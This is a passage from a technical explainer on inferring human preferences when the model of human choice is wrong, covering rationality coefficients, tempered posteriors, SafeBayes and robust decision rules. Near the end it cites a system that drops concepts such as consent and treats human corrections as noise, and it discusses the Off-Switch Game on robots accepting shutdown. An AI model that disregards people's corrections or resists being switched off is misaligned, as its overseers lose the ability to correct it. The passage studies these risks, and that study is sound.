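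If calibration is impossible, a β that is too low is safer than one that is too high. Suppose someone values B at 1 more than A but picks A by mistake. With β = 0.1, the learner gives this mistake a probability of 0.48 under the true reward. With β = 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β.

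*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes requesting the feedback with the largest worst-case information gain, using a separate human model for each kind of feedback. The method assumes those models are known, so the designer still has to check them.

### People who are still learning

Someone trying out film genres may have fixed tastes but not yet know them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can infer by watching such a person.

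An observer who assumes only that a person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best, but not how much better it is. The observer can find the best option by always guessing that it is the person's latest choice. The total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's own total loss. The observer can't learn the sizes of the rewards because two viewers may both settle on thrillers, even if one likes comedies almost as much and the other hates them.

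The observer can learn more from someone who follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β and whose estimates of their own rewards approach the truth. This person keeps choosing worse options some of the time, at rates that depend on how rewarding those options are. The observer can infer relative rewards from overall choice frequencies, because the misleading early choices make up a shrinking share of the record. These results are theoretical, and nobody has shown that real people learn in either way.

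### Learning the bias from data

A designer who doesn't know what the bias is could try to learn it from the person's choices. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to predict a person's choices from a task and its reward. They had to assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to either know the rewards for some tasks or assume that the person is close to optimal.

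With known rewards for 7,000 tasks, the researchers trained the network on those tasks, then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards of 1,000 other tasks until the network reproduced the choices in them. Without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. They tested both methods on 12 simulated people, including hyperbolic discounters and people who were over- or underconfident about the results of their actions, and measured how much true reward an agent earned by optimising the inferred reward.

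| How the network models the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimality | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

The network was an imperfect planner. When the simulated person was optimal, exact planning earned 98 percent of the maximum, while the learned networks earned about 87 percent. Exact planning also did better for the two hyperbolic discounters without added noise, even though it did not model their bias. It earned 96 to 97 percent, against 91 to 92 percent for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But exact planning averaged only 72 percent over all 12 people,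 so the learned networks were the better choice when the designer did not know what kind of person to expect.

### When a richer model makes things worse

The drop to 2.6 percent shows the danger of letting a learner adjust both the planner and the reward freely, since a wrong reward can then fit the data as well as the right one.

The same thing can happen with one extra parameter. Suppose a designer explains the impatient person's choices by adding a pull of strength b towards immediate rewards. The log odds of choosing B are d − b when A is available today and d when both rewards are delayed. The best fit is d = 1.39 and b = 2.23, so the learner concludes the person really prefers B. Another designer, who thinks people overrate their future patience, instead adds b to the log odds of B only when both rewards are delayed. The best fit has the same b but d = −0.85, so the learner concludes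 the person really prefers A.

Both models perfectly fit the choices from both menus. The original single-gap model failed its checks, which warned the designer. The richer models pass, so the designer gets no warning, and the learner acts confidently on a preference that came from the designer's choice of which bias to model. The designers can't settle who is right from choices alone, because they disagree partly about what counts as a mistake.

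An extra parameter is useful only if other evidence, such as tasks with known rewards or additional menus, limits the values it can take. The designer should also fit the model from several starting points and see whether the inferred reward stays the same. A better fit does not show that the learner has found the true reward. In the research on fitting β, the Boltzmann model fitted some extremely short-sighted simulated people almost perfectly, but so many rewards fitted equally well that the learner could not identify the true one.

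### How a wrong model chooses bad questions

In active learning, a learner chooses which questions to ask. It often picks the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. The learner calculates this gain from its human model, so it uses the model twice, once to choose the data and once to interpret them, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) note in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*.

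Suppose a person's dislike of waiting grows as the square of the wait, from 0 for no wait to 1 for an hour. The learner assumes the dislike grows linearly. If that were true, the most informative questions would be at the two ends, so the learner asks only about no wait and an hour's wait. The line through those answers puts the dislike of a half-hour wait at 0.5, when the true value is 0.25. A line fitted to answers from questions spread evenly over the hour would put it at 0.33, and its average squared error would be only a sixth as large.

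*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in simulated choices about gambles. The learner assumed that the person followed expected utility, and it could ask about 200 gambles. It learned faster from informative questions than from random ones when that assumption was correct. But when the simulated person followed prospect theory instead, the questions selected as informative led to systematically worse predictions than random questions did.

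One remedy is to assume more noise, which removed the disadvantage in experiments with straight lines and curves. But keeping the old questions and only increasing the assumed noise helped nearly as much, so the improvement came mainly from less confident predictions rather than better questions. Assuming more noise also means the learner needs more data to reach a firm conclusion.

Active learning can still help when the learner's model is only approximately right, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They simulated people making moral choices, such as which patient should receive a kidney. Active learning lost its advantage when the mismatch was large, for example when the person used a decision tree but the learner assumed a weighted sum of features. It could also do worse than random questions when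 there were many features and the person's preferences changed drastically partway through, because the learner had chosen its questions using out-of-date answers.

Tang and colleagues split the squared error of a prediction into three parts. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the best prediction available within the model, and f̂ for the learner's prediction. Then

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

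The last term is positive when the model's error and the learner's error go in the same direction. For the half-hour wait, both errors are upwards (0.08 and 0.17), so they reinforce each other. Tang and colleagues propose choosing questions that are informative, resemble the situations in which the learner will make predictions, and are likely to make the two errors cancel. When the model was wrong, their method gave the best predictions in three simulated tasks, but none of the tasks involved human preferences.

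A general fix may be hard to find. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* shows that under a wrong model, the questions ranked most informative can produce confident but incorrect conclusions. It also shows that a measure of information designed for wrong models breaks basic rules.

### Reserving questions for the model

The designer can also choose questions that separate explanations instead of questions that refine the reward. In January, present bias and a later change of mind both predict 80 percent for another question about February rewards, so the answer would not distinguish them. The question about A that day would be more useful, because present bias predicts 30 percent and a later change of mind predicts 80 percent.

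Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply a similar idea to robots. Their method finds the features that a person controlled poorly in their demonstrations, perhaps because they were attending to something else. The robot discards what it inferred about those features, keeps the rest, and asks the person to compare movements that differ in the discarded features. It also explains which features to focus on. In simulation, discarding the unreliable inferences improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the targeted questions and the explanations helped.

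Such questions can only distinguish causes the designer has thought of. Sloman and colleagues therefore suggest adding exploratory questions. The designer can draw these at random from the situations the learner will act in, and use the answers to test the model before fitting it to them. Some should repeat earlier questions, to measure noise and show whether the person answering is learning. Others should vary one suspected cause at a time.

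The reserve has to be large enough to detect the fault. With 20 reserved questions on each of the impatient person's two menus, a likelihood-ratio test at the 5 percent level would detect the difference about 90 percent of the time, but with ten on each it would often miss it. A learner with a single value gap may rate those 40 questions as wasteful, because its model treats the two menus as equivalent.

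## Weakening the update with tempered posteriors

Finding the fault in a human model can take weeks of extra questions, and sometimes nobody finds it. In the meantime, a designer who distrusts the model can make each choice count for less. The usual tool is the tempered posterior, also known as a power or fractional posterior:

p_η(θ | choices) ∝ p(choices | θ)^η · p(θ).

Here θ stands for the reward parameters, p(θ) is the prior and η is the learning rate. At η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 the choices have no effect.

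With independent choices, η = 0.1 makes ten identical choices count as one. Suppose a learner with β = 1 considers only d = 1 and d = −1, and the person picks B ten times in a row. The ordinary posterior probability that they prefer B is 99.995 percent. With η = 0.1 it is 73 percent, the same as after a single choice at η = 1.

The usual justification for Bayes' rule assumes that the model is right, but the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* describes one that doesn't. Among all distributions q over θ, the ordinary posterior is the one that minimises

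E_q[−ln p(choices | θ)] + KL(q, prior).

The first term measures how badly q fits the choices, and the second measures how far q has moved from the prior. Tempering multiplies the first term by η. This makes the tempered posterior a reasonable compromise between the data and the prior even when the model is wrong, but it does not determine which η the designer should use.

### Tempering compared with lowering β

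Lowering the rationality coefficient β also seems to make choices count for less. The formulas are similar, but the effects can be very different. Tempering turns the Boltzmann probability of option c into

exp(ηβ·r(c)) / [Σ exp(β·r(c′))]^η,

while lowering β to ηβ gives

exp(ηβ·r(c)) / Σ exp(ηβ·r(c′)).

The numerators match. The denominators differ because tempering also raises the normalising constant to the power η.

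To see the consequence, suppose a person picks B on k of n occasions. The tempered log-likelihood of a value gap d is

η·[k·β·d − n·ln(1 + exp(β·d))].

Multiplying the log-likelihood by η leaves its peak at d = ln[k/(n − k)]/β but flattens it, so with a flat prior the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√η. If the designer instead lowers β to ηβ, the peak moves to ln[k/(n − k)]/(ηβ). The fitted gap and its standard error both grow by a factor of 1/η, so the learner is as sure of the preference as before.

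The table applies this to 10,000 choices by the impatient person, who picks B 55 percent of the time overall.

| Setting | Fitted gap | Standard error | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, η = 1 | 0.20 | 0.020 | Almost exactly 100% |
| β = 0.1, η = 1 | 2.01 | 0.20 | Almost exactly 100% |
| β = 1, η = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 99.9% |

Lowering β does weaken the conclusion when something limits the size of the rewards. In the example with only d = 1 and d = −1, it has exactly the same effect as tempering. A robot that already knows the reward function can also lower β to widen its predictions of what a person will do next, whereas tempering increases the learner's uncertainty about what the person wants.

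A learner also can't infer η from the same choices in the way it infers β. Raising a probability to a smaller power makes it larger, so η = 0 always appears to fit best. Rescaling the tempered probabilities to add up to 1 would remove that problem, but it would produce the Boltzmann model with β lowered to ηβ.

### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that tempering can do more than widen a posterior. A shorter journal version appeared in 2017.

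They simulated an outcome that depends on four predictors, each with a weight of 0.1, plus noise. The learner could use up to 50 predictors and assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. In the misspecified experiment, they flipped a coin for each data point. On heads, all the predictors and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the point followed the usual formula with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance was therefore 1/40, the same as in a control experiment where the model was correct.

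These easy points made ordinary Bayes perform worse, even though they lie exactly where the best model predicts. Ordinary Bayes did very well in the control experiment, but with the easy points it favoured models with far too many predictors. Until about 100 observations, its expected squared error was about three times that of the best available model, and it overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took longer when the learner could use 100 predictors.

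The trouble comes from averaging many models, which can produce low noise at the easy points and high noise elsewhere even though no single model in the set can. If the models agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, their averaged prediction is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This average can have better log loss than the best single model, even if every model in it is poor. Ordinary Bayes is therefore a good choice for someone who only cares about log loss. But a value learner acts on the reward functions, so a mixture of bad reward functions could still mislead it even if the mixture predicts choices well.

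### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes:

1. List candidate values of η. Their main experiments used 25 values between 1 and 1/256.
2. For one value, compute the tempered posterior from all the observations before the next one.
3. For each θ, find the log loss on the next observation, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that θ gave it. Average these losses over the tempered posterior.
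4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every observation, and add up the averages.
5. Do the same for the other values of η, and choose the one with the lowest total. If several tie, choose the largest.

Step 3 must average the losses rather than the predictions. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable, and they give the person's next choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. The separate losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. SafeBayes uses the average loss of 1.20, so it penalises a posterior spread over hypotheses that disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen found that using the loss of the averaged prediction tends to select an η close to 1, which doesn't solve the problem.

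With the easy points, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same accuracy. No method could do much better, because half the observations carried very little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In a simpler version of the experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4.

Tempering improved the estimates here because it gave more influence to a prior that favoured small weights. When the noise variance is fixed, the mean of the tempered posterior equals the estimate from ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights, with a penalty of 1/η. A flat prior would not have pulled the weights towards zero.

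Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their data were "evilly chosen", and they leave open how often real data cause this problem. One alternative prior also fixed the problem, but it stopped working when they increased the share of easy points. SafeBayes can also require a lot of computation. With 10,000 choices and 25 values of η, it has to compute 250,000 posteriors, and Zafar and Nicholls consider it infeasible for large datasets when each fit takes hours.

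### Matching the posterior's width to the data

Several other methods choose η to give the posterior a suitable width. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) describes three of them alongside SafeBayes.

Holmes and Walker (2017) compare how much the learner would gain from an observation if the fitted model were true with how much it appears to gain from the real data:

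η = √(expected gain under the fitted model / average gain in the real data).

If real observations seem more informative than they should, η falls below 1.

Lyddon and colleagues (2019) choose η so that the posterior matches the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted copies of the data. With a single parameter, their formula reduces to η = J/Σ, the ratio of the two quantities that the information matrix test compares. For the shopper who sometimes misreads price labels, this is 0.54/0.67, or 0.81. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula, one version of which never gives a larger η than matching Fisher information. The resulting intervals are wider and less likely to miss the best-fitting value.

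Syring and Martin (2019) calibrate the intervals directly. The designer resamples the original record with replacement many times and computes a 95 percent interval from each new record. If fewer than 95 percent of the intervals contain the estimate from the original record, the designer lowers η and tries again. For the learner that assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the real one is 3, the ideal η is 1/9, which makes the 95 percent interval three times as wide and raises its coverage from 49 to 95 percent.

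Miller and Dunson (2019) justify tempering differently. An ordinary posterior assumes that the model produced exactly the recorded data, while their coarsened posterior assumes only that it produced something similar. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, note that a tempered posterior approximates the coarsened one. If closeness is measured by KL divergence, a convenient choice is

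η = α/(α + n),

where n is the number of choices and the designer sets α. The record then never counts for more than α choices. With α = 100, 10,000 choices count as 99, and a million count as just under 100. With a fixed η, by contrast, the learner would eventually become almost certain.

### How the methods compare

Wu and Martin tested SafeBayes and the three width-matching methods on simulated data. In one test, the learner assumed constant noise, but the real noise depended on a predictor. In another, each patient reported whether a treatment had worked, and the learner had to infer the level of improvement at which patients were equally likely to say yes or no. It assumed the logistic curve used in the Bradley–Terry model, but the real curve had a different shape. The table shows how often a nominal 95 percent interval, or region when there were several weights, contained the right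 answer in the most severe version of each test.

| Method | Uneven noise, 100 observations | Uneven noise, 400 | Wrong curve, 100 | Wrong curve, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

Calibrating the intervals directly worked best for uneven noise and gave an η of about 0.54. Lyddon and colleagues' formula gave an average η of 2.45 with 100 observations, which made an overconfident posterior even narrower. In a third test, where the noise had heavier tails than the learner assumed, most of the methods achieved close to 95 percent coverage.

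With the wrong curve, every method failed, and more data made the failure worse. As the number of patients rose from 100 to 400, the average length of Syring and Martin's intervals fell from 1.41 to 0.69, but the typical error of the estimate fell only from 0.59 to 0.50, so the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

Wu and Martin then dropped the curve and scored each threshold by how many patients fell on the wrong side of it. With 400 patients, the calibrated intervals contained the right answer 96 percent of the time, but they were nearly three times as wide. Changing what the learner fit solved a problem that tempering could not. The choice of η still mattered, because SafeBayes intervals contained the right answer only 62 percent of the time with the same scoring rule.

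These simulations did not involve preferences, but the wrong-curve test resembles a common task in preference learning. A learner might use the Bradley–Terry model to infer the discount at which a shopper becomes indifferent between two brands. If the real choice curve has a different shape, the inferred discount can be wrong in the same way.

### Choosing η by prediction

Zafar and Nicholls proposed a method that needs less computation. Their model infers which sense of a word, such as "bank", a writer intended from the words around it. It treats those neighbouring words as independent, which overstates how much information they carry. For each candidate η, they run a predictive check on the tempered posterior to see whether the log-likelihood of the real data is unusually low. They choose the lowest η whose p-value is above 10 percent. In all their examples, tempering with this η predicted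 word senses better than ordinary Bayes did, but they call the work exploratory and warn that the method doesn't always work.

Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proved that using this check to choose the learning rate η fails for ordinary linear regression with normal noise and a standard uninformative prior. If the noise variance is known, the p-value is the same for every η. If it is unknown, the p-value depends only on η and the numbers of observations and predictors, so the data don't influence the chosen η. The method then usually picks the lowest value on the designer's list. In Le's simulations, its 90 percent prediction intervals contained 97 to 99 percent of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from ordinary Bayes.

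Similarly, if the learner fits a single gap to 10,000 of the impatient person's choices, the p-value stays close to 0.5 for every η between 0.1 and 1. A designer who tries values in steps of 0.1 would therefore choose 0.1. The designer would also choose 0.1 for someone the model describes correctly, who picks B 55 percent of the time on both menus.

Choosing η by how well the learner predicts new data has a related weakness. McLatchie and colleagues proved that once the posterior has become narrow, η hardly affects predictions, whether or not the model is right. For the impatient person, lowering η from 1 to 0.1 changes the predicted share of B by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. With small samples η can matter, and they show that tempering sometimes improves predictions.

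When η barely affects predictions, chance can push the chosen value to an extreme. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated regressions with n = 100 to 5,000 observations. When the model left out a relevant predictor, the η chosen by Bayesian cross-validation fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. The data then carry the weight of about the same number of observations however many the learner collects, much as they do in the coarsened posterior. But in some settings cross-validation can select an infinite η, which puts all the probability on the single best-fitting value. A designer who wants a cautious learner should therefore cap η at 1.

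*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) describes a method that splits the data in two, fits tempered posteriors to one part and uses the other to infer a probability distribution over the learning rate η, instead of relying on a single value. The designer can score the held-out observations together, which favours posteriors that cover the best-fitting parameter value, or one at a time, which favours good predictions of single observations. The method outperformed ordinary Bayes on simulated test data and chose near-optimal values of η in a large text-analysis problem. It is most useful when there are few observations for fitting and many for choosing η.

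### When the learner converges on the wrong value

When the value that best fits the data is wrong, tempering cannot correct it. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2023) proves that, under standard conditions and with a fixed η, the average of the tempered posterior behaves just like the maximum-likelihood estimate in large samples. Tempering may therefore make the posterior as a whole more robust without making its average more robust.

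With 10,000 choices by the impatient person, the learner's 95 percent interval around 0.20 contains the gaps for both menus, −0.85 and 1.39, only if η is about 0.001 or smaller. At that value, the record counts as about 11 choices. An informative prior doesn't help much either. If the prior for the gap is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, setting η to 0.001 moves the average estimate from 0.20 to 0.14, which is closer to the prior but matches neither menu's gap.

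The width-matching methods would not lower η for this person. J equals Σ for a learner with a single gap, so the formula of Lyddon and colleagues gives η = 1. Holmes and Walker's formula also gives η = 1. The equality of J and Σ is also why the information matrix test misses the reversal.

The coarsened posterior does better if the designer can say how wrong the model might be. 1/α is the average mismatch the designer allows for, measured as a KL divergence per choice. The single-gap model's mismatch with the impatient person is 0.13, which gives an α of about 7.5. The learner would be only 61 percent sure that B is better, even after 10,000 choices. But the designer has to compare the two menus to measure that mismatch, and once they have done so they could replace the model.

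Reduced confidence also changes nothing if the learner always recommends the option with the higher average value. With a flat prior, or one centred on zero, the impatient person's learner would recommend B at every η above 0. Tempering affects its behaviour only if it can do something else when unsure, such as ask another question.

### Repeated choices and suspect data

Tempering works much better when the data contain repeats. If the impatient person's 100 choices are 20 decisions, each repeated five times out of habit, setting η to 1/5 gives exactly the posterior from the 20 decisions alone. The learner still needs the right model to interpret those decisions, but it no longer counts each one five times.

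The review of Bayesian inference under misspecification points out that a single η generally can't correct every parameter. Suppose a person gives independent answers about price but repeats each answer about comfort five times. The right η is 1 for price and 1/5 for comfort, so any single value will make the learner too cautious about price, too confident about comfort, or both. The review describes methods that avoid this by adjusting the likelihood's curvature directly.

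A designer can also temper only the data they distrust. *Semi-Modular Inference* (Carmona and Nicholls, 2020) develops this approach for models with several parts that share parameters. When the learner infers the shared parameters, it gives the trusted data full weight and raises the likelihood of the suspect data to the power η. It then fits the suspect part's own parameters using the suspect data at full weight. At η = 0, the suspect data have no effect on the shared parameters, and at η = 1 the method is ordinary Bayesian inference. Carmona and Nicholls choose η by estimating how well the result would predict new data.

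Tempering only some of the data can move the estimate even under a flat prior, where tempering all of it would not. Suppose the learner sees 5,000 of the impatient person's choices from each menu. If the designer distrusts choices made when A is available today and tempers them with η = 0.1, the fitted gap rises from 0.20 to 1.12. If the designer instead thinks people overrate their future patience and tempers the delayed choices, the gap falls to −0.64. The first learner concludes that the person prefers B and the second that they prefer A, which is the same kind of disagreement that arises when two designers model different biases.

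## Choosing cautious actions after a warning

A learner that doubts its model of the human needs an option other than choosing between A and B as before. The best response depends on how much time is available, how reliable the person's answers are, and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Response | Fits when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the puzzling input | It is a single oddity in a familiar task | The person was correcting something the model leaves out |
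| Ask | The decision can wait and the person can answer reliably | The answer has the same bias as the choices |
| Hand over control | The person understands the situation better than the learner | The person makes mistakes the learner would have avoided |
| Fall back on a safe default | There is no time to ask and a harmless option exists | The default does harm too, or the learner never leaves it |
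| Plan for the worst plausible reward | The learner must act and some errors would be severe | The learner passes up good options |

The robot arm that learned less from inefficient pushes was partly ignoring them. Ignoring human input is risky when it concerns something the learner cannot represent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an AI system that drops concepts such as consent from its hypotheses because they don't improve its score. Human corrections about consent then look like noise, and the system learns nothing general from them.

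Handing over control works only if the person is competent. Milli and colleagues note that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In their simulations, robots that considered irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than robots that considered exactly the right ones, and still earned more reward than robots that followed every order. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

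### Ask or commit

Suppose a savings app can leave the impatient person with A, commit them to B, or ask. Leaving them with A is worth 0, so committing them to B is worth the gap d. Asking reduces the value by 0.1, and we assume for now that the answer reveals which reward is better for them.

If the fitted gap of 0.20 is right, the app should commit. But the person's real preference might be the one they show when A is available today (d = −0.85) or when both rewards are delayed (d = 1.39). The last column weights these two gaps equally.

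| Option | d = 0.20 | d = −0.85 | d = 1.39 | Either −0.85 or 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person with A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commit them to B | 0.20 | −0.85 | 1.39 | 0.27 |
| Ask | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1.29 | 0.59 |

The average gap rises only from 0.20 to 0.27, but asking becomes worth more than twice as much as committing. Under the app's new estimates, B could be a serious mistake, and asking lets the app avoid it. With these two gaps, asking is the best option whenever the probability that the gap is 1.39 is between 7 and 88 percent.

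Tempering can also make asking worthwhile, but the designer may have to temper heavily. The app would ask only if η were below about 0.19 with the original 100 choices, or below about 0.002 with 10,000.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same calculation to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the person to decide. If the person approves an action exactly when it is good for them, waiting is never worse than the other two options, however confident the robot is, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

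This incentive is weaker when people make mistakes. Suppose the impatient person answers the app's question according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1. They accept B with probability 0.8 if the gap is 1.39 and 0.3 if it is −0.85. If the app does whatever they say, asking is worth ½(0.8 × 1.39 − 0.3 × 0.85) − 0.1, or 0.33, which is only slightly better than committing. In an extreme example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

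The app's question could be even less useful than that. If it asks on the day A is available, this person picks B 30 percent of the time, whichever preference is the real one. Asking and obeying is then worth 0.3 × 0.27 − 0.1, or −0.02. If the app asks a month ahead, the value is 0.8 × 0.27 − 0.1, or 0.12. Both are worse than committing without asking, because the answer depends on the timing and gives no evidence about which preference should count. The app needs a different kind of question. It could, for example, show the person both patterns in their record and ask which one they want it to follow, if the designer is willing to trust such reports over choices.

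### Setting the alarm threshold

A designer can use the same numbers to decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm. Suppose an alarm makes the app ask, and without one it commits. If the model is right and d = 0.20, an alarm wastes 0.10. If the model is wrong and the gap is −0.85 or 1.39, a missed alarm loses 0.59 − 0.27, or 0.32. The app should raise the alarm when

likelihood ratio > [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss],

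where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the recorded choices are if the model is wrong. "Wrong" here means wrong in a way that would change the decision.

If the designer initially gives the model a 5 percent chance of being wrong in this way, the threshold is 19 × 0.10/0.32, or about 5.9. In the betting test for monitoring, the gambler's wealth equals this likelihood ratio if the gambler bets on the person's true frequencies. Lowering the alarm from $20 to $5.90 would reduce the average wait from 13 pairs of choices to about eight, but it would raise the limit on the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to 17 percent.

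The threshold can change greatly with the number of decisions an answer affects. Suppose one answer would settle the app's next 30 decisions. A false alarm still wastes 0.10, but a miss now loses about 12.6. The threshold falls to 0.15, which is below the starting ratio of 1, so the app should ask before it has any evidence against the model. If an alarm shut down a service that many people rely on, false alarms would do more harm and the threshold would rise.

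This method needs a probability that the model is wrong and a list of ways it could be wrong. Both are guesses, so a designer should try several versions of each and see whether the threshold changes much.

### Penalising distance from the model

Economists have studied how to act on a model that may be wrong in ways nobody can list. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, consider economies in which households and policymakers know that their models are only approximations. Their approach comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is slightly off. The value of an action is

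V = min over p of { average payoff under p + (1/κ)·KL(p, q) },

where q is the model's probability distribution, p is any alternative distribution, and κ is the level of concern about misspecification. One way to read the formula is to imagine an adversary who changes the model's probabilities to make the action look bad, but pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change. When κ is close to 0, changes are so expensive that V is the ordinary expected value. When κ is very large, V is the worst payoff that the model considers possible.

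For the app, let q give equal weight to the gaps −0.85 and 1.39.

| Concern κ | Leave A | Commit to B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.26 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.78 | −0.03 |

At κ = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the −0.85 outcome from 50 to 90 percent when evaluating the commitment. The app asks at moderate levels of concern. Above about κ = 7, it leaves the person with A, because the worst result of asking is to lose 0.1 and learn that A was better.

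This rule gives little protection if the posterior is already too narrow. For a bell-shaped posterior with standard deviation σ, V is the average gap minus κσ²/2. After 10,000 choices by the impatient person, σ is 0.02, so a concern of 1 lowers the value of committing by only 0.0002. The reduction is small because the adversary incurs a very large penalty for moving probability to a gap that is almost impossible under the posterior.

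*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a decision maker with several models, called "structured" because each has a scientific or practical justification. The decision maker suspects that none of them is right, so the adversary may choose any other distribution but incurs a penalty based on its distance from the nearest structured model. These other distributions have no such justification and act as a "protective belt" around the structured models.

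Preparing only for the worst of the structured models is a different rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that it reflects no concern about misspecification, because it ignores every possibility outside the list. Suppose the app considers only gaps between 0.16 and 0.24, its 95 percent range after 10,000 choices. Committing is worth at least 0.16 and asking at least 0.06, so a planner that assumes the worst model on the list still commits.

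With KL divergence, the belt excludes any distribution that gives probability to an event the models rule out, because the penalty for it is infinite. The designer therefore still has to include hypotheses under which B is a mistake.

### Caution that depends on the fit

A fixed κ makes the learner equally cautious whether or not its model has predicted well. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets concern rise and fall with the evidence:

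κ = LLR / (c·t).

LLR is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the best unrestricted alternative than under the best structured model. The number of observations is t, and the constant c sets how tolerant the decision maker is. For choice data, LLR is half the likelihood-ratio statistic G². For the impatient person's 100 choices, LLR is 13.25, so κ is 0.13/c. For someone who picks B 55 percent of the time on both menus, κ is 0.

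Lanzani gives an example in which ordinary Bayesian learning does badly. An agent can bet on heads or tails in a coin toss, or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the agent considers only two models, one with a 90 percent chance of heads and one with a 40 percent chance. The 40 percent model fits better, so the agent ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average.

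Concern for misspecification can stop these losses. Under the 40 percent model, betting on tails becomes worse than staying out when κ exceeds ln 1.5, or 0.41. The model's mismatch with the real coin is 0.081 per toss, so κ settles at 0.081/c. The agent therefore stays out in the long run if c is below 0.2.

Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, some value of c ensures that in the long run the agent earns at least about as much as its safest action guarantees, and does about as well as possible if its model is nearly right. The main condition is that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. No single c works for every problem, because the harm from a given misfit depends on the decision.

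Dividing the LLR by t also matters. If concern falls too fast relative to LLR/t, the agent acts as if its best-fitting model were correct and can settle into a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as the savings app did when it only asked on the day. If concern grows too fast, for example as LLR/√t, a misspecified agent that settles on one action ends up planning only for the worst case.

Even a well-chosen rule can produce cycles. Lanzani describes a central bank whose model fits the results of cautious policies well. While the bank is cautious, its concern that the model is wrong fades, so it tries a more aggressive policy. The model fits those results badly, the concern returns, and the bank becomes cautious again. A value learner could behave the same way if its safe actions only produce familiar choices. To prevent this, the designer could keep asking some questions about unfamiliar situations during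 cautious periods.

Lanzani's agents know how much each outcome is worth to them, but a value learner has to infer this. The two models that explain the impatient person's choices perfectly disagree about which reward the person prefers. Lanzani's formula would set κ to 0 for both, so a designer who uses it still needs another source of caution.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Sometimes a designer writes the reward function by hand, and that is a human choice too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a complete statement of it. They assume that

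P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward),

where the expectation is over the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. This is the Boltzmann model again, with the designer choosing from a menu of reward functions.

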